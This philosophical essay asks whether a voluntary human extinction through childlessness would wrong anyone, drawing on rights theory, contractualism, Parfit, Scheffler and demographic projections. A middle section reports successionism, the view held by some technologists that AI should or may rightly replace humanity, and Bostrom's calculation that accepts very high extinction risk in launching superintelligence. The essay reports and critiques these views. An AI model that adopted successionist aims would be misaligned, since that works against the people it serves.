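# Would a Peaceful Human Extinction Through Childlessness Violate Anyone's Rights?

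## What would a peaceful extinction be, and why is it discussed now?

Human extinction is the disappearance of the species *Homo sapiens*. Most of the literature on it concerns catastrophes, such as an asteroid strike, a nuclear war, an engineered pandemic or an AI system that kills everyone. A peaceful extinction would happen solely because people had too few children to replace those who die, and the population would shrink until nobody was left. Philosophers have discussed the possibility since at least the nineteenth century, mostly as a thought experiment. It has lately become less remote, as birth rates have fallen in almost every country and some of the people who build AI have begun to argue that machines may rightly take humanity's place.

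In a peaceful extinction, people stop having children, or persistently have too few to maintain the population. No one is killed, sterilised or forbidden to have children. People live out their lives, and the last of them dies of old age. By then AI systems grow the food, staff the hospitals and run the economy, and they continue operating after humans are gone.

Without AI systems, an ageing society would run short of nurses, farmers and engineers long before it ran out of people. Its last members might die in misery, which would be an ordinary reason to object. If AI systems did the work, that misery could be avoided, and one can ask whether anything is wrong with the extinction itself. The AI systems would also remain after the last people died. The case leaves open whether they have experiences or any moral standing.

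Some writers define "humanity" more broadly. The philosopher Nick Bostrom has defined it as Earth-originating intelligent life. Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, who defend longtermism (the view that the far future matters greatly to what we should do now), include any descendants of comparable moral status, even non-biological ones. By such definitions, humanity might not be extinct on a planet populated only by sufficiently advanced AI systems. But that conclusion depends only on a definition and won't satisfy someone who minds the end of the biological species, so "human" here means a member of that species.

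### Claims, liberties and victims

In the 1910s, the American jurist Wesley Hohfeld distinguished several meanings of the word "right". If Ana lends Ben a hundred dollars, she has a *claim* that he repay her, and he owes her a duty to repay. Ana also has a *liberty* to paint her kitchen green, which means only that she has no duty not to. A liberty to remain childless is the absence of a duty to have children. Anyone who thinks that a peaceful extinction violates a right therefore has to find a claim that somebody should have children, and say who holds that claim and who has the duty to fulfil it.

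*Wronging* someone means failing to give that particular person what you owe them. Ben wrongs Ana if he keeps money he owes her. Many people think an act can also be wrong when it wrongs no one, such as destroying the last copy of a symphony for fun when nobody would ever have heard it again. Others think an act is wrong only if it wrongs someone.

Ideas about what is good and bad divide in the same way. On a *person-affecting view*, what matters morally is how acts affect particular people. An *impersonal reason* does not depend on anyone's interests, claims or status. For example, an impersonal reason for creating happy people would be that a world with more happiness is better, whoever enjoys it.

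A violent extinction would wrong each of the eight billion people killed, and it would also end whatever impersonal value the human future would have had, so nobody needs to decide which of the two explains the horror. A peaceful extinction involves no killing. If it still seems wrong, then either it wrongs someone less obvious, or there is an impersonal reason against it, or the feeling is mistaken.

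### Going extinct and being extinct

The philosopher Émile P. Torres, who calls this field existential ethics, distinguishes *going extinct*, the process by which humanity ends, from *being extinct*, the state afterwards. The distinction is similar to that between dying and being dead. Someone may fear the pain of dying but not non-existence, or may dread non-existence even if dying were painless.

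Nearly everyone agrees that extinction would be bad, at least to the extent that it made people suffer or cut their lives short against their will. Torres classifies views on extinction by what they add to this claim.

Equivalence views hold that extinction is exactly as bad as the process of going extinct, and that the absence of people afterwards does not count. On these views, a catastrophe that killed everyone would be the worst of all catastrophes because it would have the most victims, but the extinction itself would add no separate moral problem. If people everywhere freely chose to have no children, and nobody suffered as a result, the extinction would not be bad. Jan Narveson, a philosopher who combines utilitarianism with a person-affecting view, drew this conclusion and held that we have no obligation to keep the species going. Torres also holds an equivalence view, with some qualifications.

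According to further-loss views, being extinct is also bad. The loss may be the happiness of everyone who would have lived, art and science, or projects that take many generations and would now stay unfinished. People who hold such a view have to assess the aftermath as well as the process, and may condemn an extinction even if the process was faultless. Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian, seems to have been the first to spell this out. He saw nothing obviously wrong with one person's celibacy but thought a universal refusal to have children would be the greatest crime conceivable.

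Pro-extinctionists think human extinction would be better than humanity's continued existence, because of the suffering in human life or the damage humans do to other animals and the living world. They can think this and still consider an empty world bad. The best-known defender of the view is David Benatar, who argues that coming into existence is always a harm. He distinguishes *killing-extinction*, in which something kills people off, from *dying-extinction*, in which people die in the usual way and leave no successors, and he considers only the second permissible. Most pro-extinctionists agree. The Voluntary Human Extinction Movement, an environmentalist group, asks people to stop having children and has the motto "May we live long and die out". Exceptions to this majority view include the Gaia Liberation Front, a fringe group that has urged its readers to exterminate humanity with engineered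 viruses.

Peaceful extinction is somewhat narrower than Benatar's dying-extinction. Humanity could also die out without anyone being killed if a virus made everybody infertile or a law banned births. Neither would count as peaceful extinction, because each would take away people's choice about whether to have children.

Equivalence and further-loss theorists both condemn the violent scenarios, so their disagreement becomes clear in the peaceful one.

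### How long it would take

If all births stopped tomorrow, the last people would be today's newborns. The longest documented human life lasted 122 years, so humans would be extinct in about 120 years.

The slow version takes far longer. Demographers measure fertility as the average number of children per woman, and the replacement level in a country with low mortality is about 2.1. The figure has a simple derivation, which the economists Geruso and Spears, in *With a Whimper*, set out. About 105 boys are born for every 100 girls. A hundred women must therefore have 205 babies between them to produce a hundred daughters, plus one or two more to allow for girls who die before adulthood. With steady fertility *f*, each generation is about *f*/2.1 times the size of the one before, and after *g* generations a population of eight billion has become

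8 billion × (*f*/2.1)^*g*.

At a fertility of 1.4 children per woman, each generation is two-thirds the size of the one before, and eight billion people fall to about 140 million after ten generations. At 1.05, each generation is half the size of the one before, and the population falls below one person after 33 generations. The table lists other fertility rates and places that had roughly those rates in the early 2020s.

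| Children per woman | Roughly the rate of | Size of each generation relative to the last | Population after ten generations | Generations until fewer than one person remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.8 | South America | 0.86 | 1.7 billion | 148 |
| 1.66 | United States | 0.79 | 760 million | 97 |
| 1.4 | Japan | 0.67 | 140 million | 57 |
| 1.2 | East Asia | 0.57 | 30 million | 41 |
| 1.05 | slightly above South Korea | 0.50 | 8 million | 33 |

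If a generation lasts thirty years, ten generations take three centuries and 33 take about a thousand years. The formula ignores changes in lifespan and in the population's age structure. Age structure matters a good deal at the start because of what demographers call momentum. Economics Observatory's *How could falling birth rates reshape the global economy* explains that the large cohorts born when birth rates were higher are now reaching childbearing age, so the population keeps growing for decades after the average family has become small.

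### Where birth rates stand

The UN (2024) projected that world population would rise from 8.2 billion in 2024 to about 10.3 billion in the mid-2080s, then fall to 10.2 billion by 2100. In September 2026 the UN still listed this edition of its *World Population Prospects* as its flagship. John Wilmoth, the head of the UN Population Division, put the chance of a peak this century at about 80%, according to AP's *World population is projected to grow from 8.2 billion to a peak*. A decade earlier the figure was around 30%. Fertility was below 2.1 births per woman in 131 of 237 countries and areas, home to about 68% of the world's people, according to the UN's 2024 fertility report, as summarised in Space Daily's *More than two-thirds of the world's people now live in countries* (2026).

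Newer estimates are lower. Marginal Revolution's *The Economics of a Shrinking World* (2026) reproduces the abstract of an August 2026 paper by the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick, who think that humanity is probably already below replacement for the first time in its history. They fitted a model to data from 236 countries since 1950 and found that the country-specific trend was downward in 219 and levelling off in none. The Chinese news outlet 红星新闻, in *新研究：2026年全球生育率或首次跌破更替水平，人口峰值将提前至2056年* (2026), reports that they project the population will peak at 9 billion in 2056, about three decades before the UN's projected peak. Their estimate of global fertility, about 2.2 or lower, can still be below replacement because the usual threshold of 2.1 applies to countries where few children die, and the world average needs to be a little higher.

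There is also little precedent for recovery. In *With a Whimper*, Geruso and Spears counted 27 countries with good records in which women born in some year since 1950 averaged fewer than 1.9 children over their lives. The average has not since risen above two in any of them. If the whole world settled at the American rate of 1.66, they calculate, births would fall from about 140 million a year to under 10 million by 2445, a number last seen around 800 BCE. Fewer than 30 billion people would be born from now on, compared with 120 billion so far. In a later paper, *The Likelihood of Persistently Low Global Fertility* (2026), they concluded more cautiously that long-lasting low fertility is likely, though uncertain.

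### Why numbers might not fall to zero

A well-known reason to doubt that a long population decline would end in extinction is that birth rates differ between groups. Some groups, often religious ones, have many more children than their neighbours, and if the children stay in the group, it makes up a growing share of the population.

Suppose that 99% of eight billion people belong to groups that average 1.4 children per woman. The remaining 1%, 80 million people, have twice as many children as replacement requires, and four-fifths of those children stay in the group. The minority then grows by a factor of 1.6 each generation. After ten generations, the majority has shrunk to roughly 140 million, not counting people who join it, and the minority has grown to nearly nine billion. In *Composition Beats Collapse*, Galiani and Sosa (2025) found a similar result using a model of how parents pass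 on their culture, fitted to American and world data. In their model, high-fertility groups that retain their children become a larger share of the population until the total grows again, and extinction is unlikely even if fertility is below replacement in every country.

However, Arenberg, Kuruc and colleagues (2022) showed in *Intergenerational Transmission Is Not Sufficient for Positive Long-Term Population Growth* that the mechanism works only for some birth and retention rates. Let *F* be the number of daughters per woman in the high-fertility group and *p* the share of those daughters who stay in the group. If nobody joins from outside, the group shrinks whenever *p* × *F* is less than 1, even if its families are large. A modest inflow may not be enough to prevent decline. In one of their examples, high-fertility women have 1.2 daughters each and low-fertility women have 0.33. The high-fertility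 group keeps 80% of its daughters and gains 25% of the low-fertility group's daughters. Fertility runs in families in this example, yet the population still declines by a little over 1% a generation.

Their other, empirical objection is that high-fertility groups are having fewer children too. In 46 of 48 mostly developing countries, fertility by age 30 fell from one cohort of women to the next. It also fell in all 16 subgroups of Indian women, divided by region, religion, schooling and urban or rural residence. In the United States, religious and non-religious women born in the 1970s both had about a fifth fewer children over their lifetimes than their counterparts born in the 1940s.

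This seems to be a good reply to anyone who is sure that the population will recover, but it gives much less reason to expect it to fall to zero. A single group for which *p* × *F* stays above 1 is enough to keep the species going, and such a group has many chances to appear over the thousand years or more that a slow decline to zero would take. Geruso and Spears call it silly to extend their curve downward forever, and see little chance that it would hold until the last couple has only one child. They worry instead that a population of a few million or a few hundred million might be too small to survive a disaster that a larger one could withstand, in which case the extinction would end violently.

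A fully peaceful extinction would need a lasting cause that reached every group, including the most devout and secluded. Fernández-Villaverde and Norrick conjecture that modernity itself drives the present decline, because it makes a third child expensive and makes it easier to have no children. Advanced AI might take this further by offering company, care in old age and occupation to people with no family, though this is speculative. If the cause were instead a slow loss of human influence over the economy and culture, which some researchers call gradual disempowerment, one could question how free the choice was.

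### From Moravec to the successionists

The idea that machines might inherit the world from a humanity that quietly dies out is older than the present fall in birth rates. Hans Moravec, a roboticist at Carnegie Mellon University, gave a classic account of it in *Mind Children* (1988). He expected intelligent robots to outgrow their makers within a century or so and saw them as humanity's offspring. People would live for a time on the robots' labour and then, like aged parents, "silently fade away". Moravec thought little would be lost, since the robots could remember almost everything about us. Much of the argument relies on the family metaphor. Parents do not usually think themselves wronged when their children outlive them, so if the robots are our children, the end of biological humanity is an ordinary succession. A critic would dispute that they are our children in any sense that matters.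 *The AI Apocalypse* (Thelot 2026) names Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil as forerunners of the techno-utopian hopes now current in the AI industry.

The view that AI should replace humanity, or may rightly do so, is now called successionism. Sigal Samuel traced its spread in Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026). In 2015 Larry Page, a co-founder of Google, accused Elon Musk of "speciesism" for wanting to hold digital minds back. From 2022 the effective accelerationism movement, founded by the physicist Guillaume Verdon, urged developing AI as fast as possible and professed no special loyalty to biological life.

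By 2025 people were holding symposiums on the idea. In June, WIRED reported on one called "Worthy Successor", held in a San Francisco mansion. Its organiser, Daniel Faggella, holds that the moral aim of advanced AI should be to create an intelligence so capable and wise that we would gladly let it, rather than humanity, decide the future of life. Samuel attended a second symposium that September at the New York Academy of Sciences, where the audience included employees of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and xAI. A researcher at a large AI company told Samuel that it would be all right if no humans survived, because AI systems had learned from human writing and so the human spirit would in some sense live on.

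It is hard to tell how many people hold this view. Vox describes it as influential rather than fringe, but guests at an invitation-only symposium on the subject are a poor sample of the industry. David A. Price, in a 2025 Wall Street Journal essay on the "Cheerful Apocalyptics", judged it a niche position with some prominent believers. The essay discusses Richard Sutton, who had won the Turing Award, the highest honour in computer science, that March. *The Memetics of AI Successionism*, an online essay from October 2025, attributes the view's appeal to psychological strain. People working on a technology they suspect may end humanity relieve that strain with a story in which the ending is good and they are the heroes. Even if this explains why people hold the view, it doesn't show whether the view is correct.

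Torres (2026) objects in *"AI Successionism" Is Dangerously Misleading* that the label makes the group look smaller than it is, because many technologists who reject successionism still want "posthumans" to supplant the biological species, provided the posthumans are transformed versions of people like themselves, perhaps with minds uploaded to computers. The same month, Musk wrote on X that spreading superintelligence to the stars would be a great success for a "biological bootloader". A bootloader is a small program that starts up a larger one. Torres (2026) reports in *Would the Singularity Foment War?* that many readers took Musk to mean that AI should replace us.

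Others in the industry expect something similar without wishing for it. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) describes a developer at a large AI laboratory who saw no alternative to permanent rule by a superintelligence, hopefully a benevolent one. The developer did not prefer this outcome but considered it better than everyone dying.

Few of these successionists have described how the last humans would die. The obvious objection to a successionist who would accept a massacre is that it would violate the rights of everyone it killed. That objection doesn't apply to one who follows Moravec and expects people to grow old in comfort and leave no children.

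## What do individual rights forbid, and what do they leave open?

A peaceful extinction violates someone's rights only if people owe it to someone to have children. Several philosophers have argued that nobody is owed this, and some of them conclude that such an extinction would not be wrong at all.

### The argument that it violates no rights

The case for permissibility has five steps:

1. Each living person has a claim that others not kill, injure or sterilise them without their consent.
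2. Each living person has a liberty not to have children, so nobody has a claim that they do.
3. People violate a right only when they fail to give its holder what they owe.
4. In a peaceful extinction, nobody kills, injures or sterilises anyone, and people who have no children merely use their liberty.
5. So nobody violates anyone's rights.

Whether extinction through childlessness violates anyone's rights depends mainly on the liberty not to have children. If Ana has no duty to anyone to have children, then nobody has a claim that she should, including her partner, her parents, her neighbours and the state. Nor do the dead, the unborn or humanity as a whole, if these can hold claims at all. An objector needs to show only that one of these parties does have such a claim.

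It is hard to find a living person whose rights are violated when someone else chooses not to have children. Suppose Ana's parents long for grandchildren. They may be deeply disappointed, but few people would say that she owes them a child. Having one would mean pregnancy, childbirth and about two decades of care, and we don't usually accept claims that large on another person's body and time, even from people in much greater need. For example, a stranger who will die without one of Ana's kidneys has no claim to it. A promise might create an exception. If Ana promised her husband before the wedding that they would have children, he may have a complaint when she refuses. But he can release her from the promise, and many childless people never made one.

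The most direct way to prevent such an extinction would be for a government to force people to have children, but this would violate the rights of everyone it forced. If nobody has a right that others reproduce, the government could not defend the policy as protecting someone else's right.

The argument assumes that if each person is free to do something, they are still free to do it when everyone else does it too. One can question this, because acts that are harmless individually sometimes do harm together.

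### Who can hold a right?

The people who would otherwise have been born are the most obvious candidates for the missing claim. Whether they can hold it depends on what it takes to have a right. *The Rights of Animals and Unborn Generations* (1974), by the American philosopher of law Joel Feinberg, examines what kinds of being can have rights. Feinberg understood a right as a claim to something and against someone, which legal rules or an enlightened conscience require us to recognise.

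A rock clearly can't have rights. Neither can the Taj Mahal, even though its custodians have a duty to keep it in repair. That duty concerns the building but isn't owed to it, because the building has no wishes or aims and so no good of its own. The custodians protect it for the sake of people who care about it. But if someone leaves money for a dog's care, the trustee has to look after the dog's own interests, and a trustee who embezzles the money denies the dog its due.

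Feinberg drew his *interest principle* from comparisons like these. It states that the beings that can have rights are exactly those that have, or can have, interests. He gave two reasons. First, someone must be able to represent a right-holder, and a being without interests has nothing to represent. Second, a right-holder must be able to benefit in its own person, and nothing can benefit or harm a being without interests. The principle doesn't determine which rights these beings have. Ana's parents, for example, have an interest in grandchildren, but it takes a further moral argument to turn that interest into a claim on her.

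Feinberg thought future generations have rights against us. People living five centuries from now will need fertile soil and fresh air, whoever they turn out to be. He compared us to someone who sees shadowy human forms in the distance. We don't know who they are or how many there are, but we know enough to have a duty not to throw bombs in their direction.

These rights, however, depend on the people coming to exist. Similarly, the law can protect an unborn child's right to inherit property, but the right lapses if the child dies before birth. On this model, a right to a habitable planet makes sense for people who will exist, but a right to come into existence does not. Nobody has an interest in existing before they exist, and if they never exist, they never have an interest that anyone could thwart.

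Feinberg began the essay by assuming that human beings would still exist in five hundred years, but he dropped that assumption near the end. He imagined everyone alive voluntarily agreeing never to have children again, perhaps because the whole world had converted to an ascetic religion that demanded abstinence, and the species dying out within decades. He was inclined to conclude that this "suicide of our species" would be "deplorable, lamentable, and a deeply moving tragedy", but would violate no one's rights. He added that any species capable of such an agreement would be biologically unsuited to survival, but this doesn't support his point about rights.

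He held the conclusion tentatively, allowing that a right to come into existence might have some basis other than an interest in existing, though he could think of none. The view also has an odd consequence. A generation that will have descendants owes them a liveable world, but it could apparently avoid this duty by having no descendants. Other conditional duties work the same way, though that may seem too convenient here. For example, people have a duty to keep promises only if they make them.

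### Is there a duty to keep the species going?

Jan Narveson (1967) had used the comparison with promises seven years earlier in *Utilitarianism and New Generations*, where he argued that a duty to keep promises does not oblige us to make as many as possible. He was answering a common objection to utilitarianism, that it would require people to have as many children as they could, provided the children would be more happy than miserable. He reached Feinberg's conclusion by arguing from happiness rather than rights.

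Narveson read the classical utilitarians Jeremy Bentham and John Stuart Mill as holding that everyone should be as happy as possible. This means that if a person exists, that person should be as happy as possible. It does not follow that more people should exist. Narveson thought that whenever we have a duty, we must be able to say whose happiness is at stake.

One might reply that a happy child raises the general happiness. Suppose there are *N* people with a total happiness of *N*, so that the average is 1, and a new child would have a happiness of 2. The average then becomes

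(*N* + 2) / (*N* + 1),

which is greater than 1. In a population of a hundred it rises to about 1.01. Yet none of the hundred is any happier. Nor is the child happier than before, because there was no "before" for the child. Narveson imagined a king who tells his subjects, the Fervians, that their general happiness is about to increase, because a city of extremely happy Martians will soon join the kingdom. The average would indeed go up, but no Fervian would have any reason to celebrate.

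He also argued that someone breaks a duty of the form "for every person, make that person as happy as you can" only if there is an actual person whom they have failed to make happy. A man without a son has not failed to make his son happy. But if a couple knowingly have a child with a lifelong painful disease, there is an actual person whose suffering they could have prevented. So the expected misery of a child can give its parents a duty not to have it, but its expected happiness cannot give them a duty to have it.

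At the end of the paper, Narveson considered whether there is any moral point in the existence of the human race as such. He thought there was none on utilitarian grounds. People may prefer a universe with people in it, but he regarded that preference as a matter of taste.

He did allow one possible exception. If the existing population would suffer unless it grew, the public could perhaps require people to have children and punish those who were able to but did not. He thought such cases extremely rare. An ageing society might be one if it had no AI systems to do the work. A defender of individual rights would probably reject the exception even then, because punishing people for childlessness denies them the liberty on which the rights argument depends.

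Narveson (1983), in *On the survival of mankind*, found no obligation to perpetuate humanity on contractualist or libertarian grounds either, because people who do not exist cannot take part in a contract or hold rights that limit what the living may do. In a later essay, Narveson summarized the 1967 paper as the view that utilitarianism commits us to making people happy, not to making happy people.

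The arithmetic shows that an extra happy person need not make anyone happier, but not that making someone happier is the only kind of improvement that matters morally. The utilitarian J. J. C. Smart preferred a universe with two million happy beings to one with a million who were just as happy. When Narveson answered that this was taste and not morality, he assumed that every moral reason rests on somebody's gain or loss. Smart's preference directly challenges that assumption.

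### From violating no rights to doing nothing wrong

Even if the rights argument succeeds, it establishes only that nobody violates anyone's rights. To conclude that nobody does anything wrong, one also needs what the British philosopher Derek Parfit called the *No Complainants Claim*, the claim that an act can be wrong only if there is, or will be, someone whom it has wronged. Parfit (2017) connected it with the moral theory of the American philosopher T. M. Scanlon in *Future People, the Non-Identity Problem, and Person-Affecting Principles*. Parfit (1987) had already suggested that on Scanlon's theory an act is wrong only if somebody has a complaint that nobody can answer.

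The No Complainants Claim differs from the claim that an act can't be wrong if it is worse for no one, because people can wrong someone without making that person worse off. Parfit thought some of the clearest cases involve the dead. If Ben breaks a promise to his late father, it is hard to say that his father is now worse off, but Ben may still have wronged him. So someone who accepts the No Complainants Claim can still consider complaints on behalf of past people.

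Parfit opened the 2017 paper with a case much like a peaceful extinction. Suppose we discover how to live for a thousand years, but in a way that leaves us unable to have children. Everyone chooses the long life and gains centuries, and human history ends when the last of them dies. If an outcome can be worse only when it is worse for someone, the end of history is not a worse outcome. If acts that are worse for no one also can't be wrong, nobody has acted wrongly.

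He rejected both conclusions. He believed that our successors might achieve so much over the next million or billion years that their absence would probably be very much worse, and that choosing it would be wrong. But he did not think the permissive principles were obviously mistaken, and he granted that the No Complainants Claim has psychological and moral force. He wrote that he would come back to it, but he died on the morning of 2 January 2017, the day after submitting the unfinished draft.

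### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

Elizabeth Finneron-Burns's *What's Wrong with Human Extinction?* (2017) develops the permissive case within Scanlon's contractualism. According to Scanlon, an act is wrong if it would be disallowed by any set of principles that no one could reasonably reject as a basis for informed, unforced, general agreement. To apply the test, one takes a principle that would permit the act and compares the burdens people would bear if everyone followed it with the burdens other people would bear under the alternatives. Roughly, someone can reasonably reject a principle if it burdens them more heavily than some alternative would burden anyone else.

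For Scanlon, a reason for rejecting a principle must be an individual's own and can't appeal to impersonal value. If a principle allows people to flood a valley, a hiker may object that she would lose the walks she loves, but not that the valley is valuable in itself.

Finneron-Burns considers four reasons for thinking extinction wrong:

- It would prevent millions of people from being born.
- It would mean the loss of rational life and civilisation.
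- It would cause existing people pain or death.
- It would involve various psychological traumas.

She argues that a contractualist can admit only the pain and death of existing people and the psychological traumas.

The loss of civilisation fails as an objection because it is impersonal. A universe without music or mathematics burdens no one if no one is there to miss them. A composer who despairs because nobody will ever play her work has a personal reason to object, but her objection is about the prospect's effect on her, so it belongs with the psychological traumas.

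Finneron-Burns argues that possible people cannot reject a principle that permits others not to create them. If others follow the principle, these people never exist and bear no burden, so there is nobody from whose standpoint one could reject it. Following the philosopher Rivka Weinberg, she denies that they have an interest in existing, because one has to exist in order to have interests. She adds that if possible people could object to their non-existence, and if existence carried enough weight, almost every principle would be open to objection and ordinary daily life would be wrong. This is because the timing of a conception affects which child results, so nearly anything we do prevents some possible people from existing.

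Not every contractualist has to accept this. Beard and Kaczmarek (2019), in *On the Wrongness of Human Extinction*, argue that contractualists could grant possible people some claim to the benefit of existence, with less weight than the claims of actual people. They concede that contractualists don't have to grant it.

If only existing people count, whether a kind of extinction is wrong depends on what happens to them. On Finneron-Burns's account, a nuclear war that ended humanity would be wrong because of the pain and early deaths it caused. Anyone it would kill could reject a principle that permitted it. The war would be wrong for the same reason if a few people survived to rebuild.

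Secretly sterilising the whole population would shorten no one's life, but it would still be wrong because it would cause severe distress and deprive people who wanted children of the chance to have them. An asteroid strike would have a natural cause, but if people could deflect the asteroid and chose not to, those it would kill could reject a principle that allowed others to do nothing.

If everyone freely agreed to have no more children, and nobody suffered physically or mentally as a result, no one would have an admissible objection, so extinction would not be wrong. Finneron-Burns admits that she struggles to imagine everyone really agreeing to this.

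That admission damages the argument less than it may seem to. Suppose one man, Carl, wants humanity to continue and is sad that it won't. His sadness is a personal reason, so he may put it forward. But he has to compare a principle that lets people remain childless even if the species will end with one that requires them to have children when numbers fall too low. The second principle would force people who don't want children to go through pregnancy and bring up a family. That burden seems heavier than Carl's sadness, and if it is, he can't reasonably reject the first principle. Unanimity would guarantee that nobody had a good objection, but an extinction could be permissible without it. If the last people lived in despair, their objection would be much weightier than Carl's.

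In the slow decline described earlier, nobody agrees to end the species. Billions of people decide how many children to have, most without considering extinction. Under the contractualist test, they don't need to agree about humanity's future as long as no one could reasonably reject the principle that lets them choose how many children to have.

Finneron-Burns also distinguishes between what is wrong and what is bad. An earthquake, for example, is bad even though nobody has acted wrongly. Her argument is about whether people would act wrongly in ending the species or failing to save it, and it is compatible with thinking the resulting world would be bad. Feinberg makes a similar distinction in describing a tragedy that violates no rights. Western University's profile of Finneron-Burns lists a current project on whether causing or allowing extinction would be bad or wrong, and on whether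 people owe it to their ancestors to preserve the species.

### Counting only the people who are alive

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) asks how soon the world should launch superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any human. He takes a person-affecting perspective that counts only the interests of people who already exist, leaving out anyone whose existence depends on what we choose.

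His simplest model compares launching at once with never launching. Without superintelligence, people alive today have about 40 years left on average. If the launch goes well, medicine could keep everyone's risk of death at the level of a healthy 20-year-old, and they could expect about 1,400 more years. If it goes badly, everyone dies immediately. Where *x* is the probability that it goes badly, launching increases life expectancy if

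(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40,

which holds as long as *x* is below about 97%. Even if success added only 20 years to people's lives, the acceptable risk would be as high as 1 − 40/60, or about 33%. In his more elaborate models it is often better to wait while safety improves, though usually not for long.

In this calculation, the end of humanity is bad only for what it takes from people who are now alive. Two futures in which they live equally long and equally well receive the same score, even if humanity continues for a thousand generations in one and ends with them in the other. A peaceful extinction therefore does not change the result, while Parfit's thousand-year lives would be an enormous gain. Bostrom notes that people may also have preferences about future generations, but the model leaves those preferences out.

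But respecting people's claims is different from maximising their expected years of life. By Bostrom's formula, a launch with a 90% chance of killing everyone would raise average life expectancy from 40 years to 140. On most accounts of rights, imposing that gamble on eight billion people without their consent would violate their claims, however much it raised the average. A peaceful extinction involves no such gamble, so a defender of rights can condemn the launch and still permit the childlessness. Someone who counts only expected years of life would object to neither.

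Bostrom does not offer the calculation as a complete moral view. He leaves for future work the impersonal perspective, in which risks to humanity's survival become central, and he says his analysis alone does not support any particular policy.

### Could it be wrong without wronging anyone?

Scanlon limits his own theory in a similar way. In the introduction to *Morality and Responsibility*, a collection of his papers, Scanlon (2025) recalls that he first presented contractualism as an account of morality. By the time he wrote *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he had come to think that it left out several things people commonly call moral faults, such as not caring about developing one's talents, failing to care about one's children, and some attitudes towards sex. He therefore claims to explain only the part of morality that concerns what people owe to one another.

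A contractualist who finds nothing wrong with a peaceful extinction has thus shown that nobody could complain of getting less than others owed them, but other criticisms remain possible. A gifted pianist who gives up playing out of laziness owes her music to no one, yet one might still fault her for wasting her gift. Someone could similarly fault a humanity that let itself die out through indifference. Whether that criticism would be fair depends on what is valuable about human life continuing, which a theory of what people owe to one another does not settle.

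Parfit objected that this limit makes Scanlon's theory trivial, since it would then explain only whichever part of morality happened to fit it. Scanlon replies that we have different reasons to care about these different faults, which he takes to show that they belong to separate subjects. If he is right, people who feel that something is wrong with a peaceful extinction may be responding to one of these other subjects, even if they can't name anyone it would wrong.

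The No Complainants Claim would rule out this possibility, but two of Parfit's cases give a reason to doubt it. Any child that Sarah conceives will have a disease that causes no symptoms until it kills the child at forty. Most people think she may have a child anyway, because the child's life is likely to be well worth living. Clare's situation is the same, except that she can wait two months and conceive a different child who will live to eighty. Most people think she acts wrongly if she doesn't wait. Yet she treats her child exactly as Sarah treats hers, and Sarah does not wrong her child. So if Clare acts wrongly, she does so without wronging anyone.

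A defender of the claim could deny that Clare does anything wrong, as the philosopher David Boonin does about a similar case. He compares it to failing to give a small sum that would save a distant child's life, which most people also do not consider wrong. Parfit replies that the comparison depends on the cost of giving. If waiting would burden nobody and had no other moral flaw, it is very hard to believe that Clare may just as well not wait.

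Parfit's argument seems stronger here, but it does not by itself show that a peaceful extinction would be wrong. Clare will have a child in either case, and her choice is between a shorter life and a longer one. The choice about extinction is between future lives and none. Parfit considered this a harder question, and acknowledged that some people do not think the existence of additional people makes things better. If the No Complainants Claim is false, a peaceful extinction could be wrong even though it wrongs nobody, but its critics would still have to explain what makes it wrong.

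## Would the last generation be wronged?

If a peaceful extinction wrongs any living person, it probably wrongs those who are alive near the end. Much of what they do may become pointless, and they will grow old with few or no younger people around them. Finneron-Burns counts psychological suffering of this kind among the few admissible reasons for objecting to extinction. The strength of this objection depends on what the last people would lose and whether anyone owed it to them.

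### Scheffler's infertile world

The American philosopher Samuel Scheffler (2012), in *The Afterlife*, argued that the last generation would lose a great deal. By "afterlife" he meant only that other people go on living after one's own death. He first imagined that you will live a normal lifespan, but an asteroid will destroy the Earth thirty days after you die. Most people would find this horrifying, though partly because it would cut short the lives of people they love. To remove those early deaths from the example, he turned to P. D. James's novel *The Children of Men* (1992), in which no woman has given birth for more than 25 years. Everyone can live out a normal life, but nobody will be born after them.

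In the novel, suicides rise and most people sink into apathy. They lose interest even in sex, and the government runs pornography shops to try to revive that interest in case fertility returns. Scheffler found the core of the novel plausible, though he gave the book no special authority. His *afterlife conjecture* is that people in an infertile world would lose confidence in the value of many of their activities, see less reason to pursue them and care less about them.

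Cancer research is Scheffler's clearest example. A cure may be decades away, and most of the people it would save have not been born. Other activities depend on the future less obviously. A novelist may write for readers she will never meet, and someone who keeps up a religious tradition hopes to hand it on. More speculatively, Scheffler suggested that we picture a good human life as part of a chain of generations, so even a fine meal or a good book might mean less to people who knew the chain was about to end. He made exceptions for friendship and relief from severe pain, which would probably still matter.

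He argued that everyone now alive will die, and hardly anyone regards that as a catastrophe. The infertile world adds only that no new people will be born. If that would drive people to despair, he concluded, then in one respect the existence of unborn strangers matters more to us than our own survival. Hiller (2023), in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, objects that the novel combines two losses, the death of everyone alive and the absence of anyone to follow them, so it can't show which is worse. Hiller recommends that philosophers use social science to find out how people value future generations, because that is an empirical question. The objection seems right, but it does little to weaken the last generation's complaint, since they would suffer both losses.

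The conjecture concerns what people would feel, and their feelings could be mistaken. Scheffler imagined a drug that makes people falsely believe humanity will continue. Few of us would think that taking it made cancer research worthwhile again. So we seem to believe that the value of such work depends on later people actually existing, not just on our confidence that they will. Scheffler thought this belief was correct for projects with a distant goal, but he was less certain about intellectual work.

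### Would despair be justified?

The philosopher Susan Wolf thinks lasting despair would be a mistake. According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' review of *Death and the Afterlife*, the book that grew out of Scheffler's lectures, Wolf accepts that news that humanity would die out would disorient people at first, but she sees no good reason they should not eventually "snap out of it". In her view, they could still "create beauty, gain wisdom and help each other".

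Harry Frankfurt, another of Scheffler's commentators, reaches a similar view for a different reason. He argues that music, friendship and creative work are partly valuable in themselves, and would keep that value whoever came next. According to the study questions in Oxford University Press' *How the Afterlife Matters*, he thinks that painting and novel-writing would not lose their importance, and that people would probably react to the end in different ways.

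In *Doomsday Needn't Be So Bad*, Timmerman tests Scheffler's claim with an example. Alice is carving an ice sculpture for a one-night exhibition. It will melt by dawn, nobody may photograph it, and she expects no one to discuss it afterwards. Halfway through, she learns that humanity has become infertile. The same guests will admire the sculpture just as much as she expected, so it is hard to see why carving it should now be worth less.

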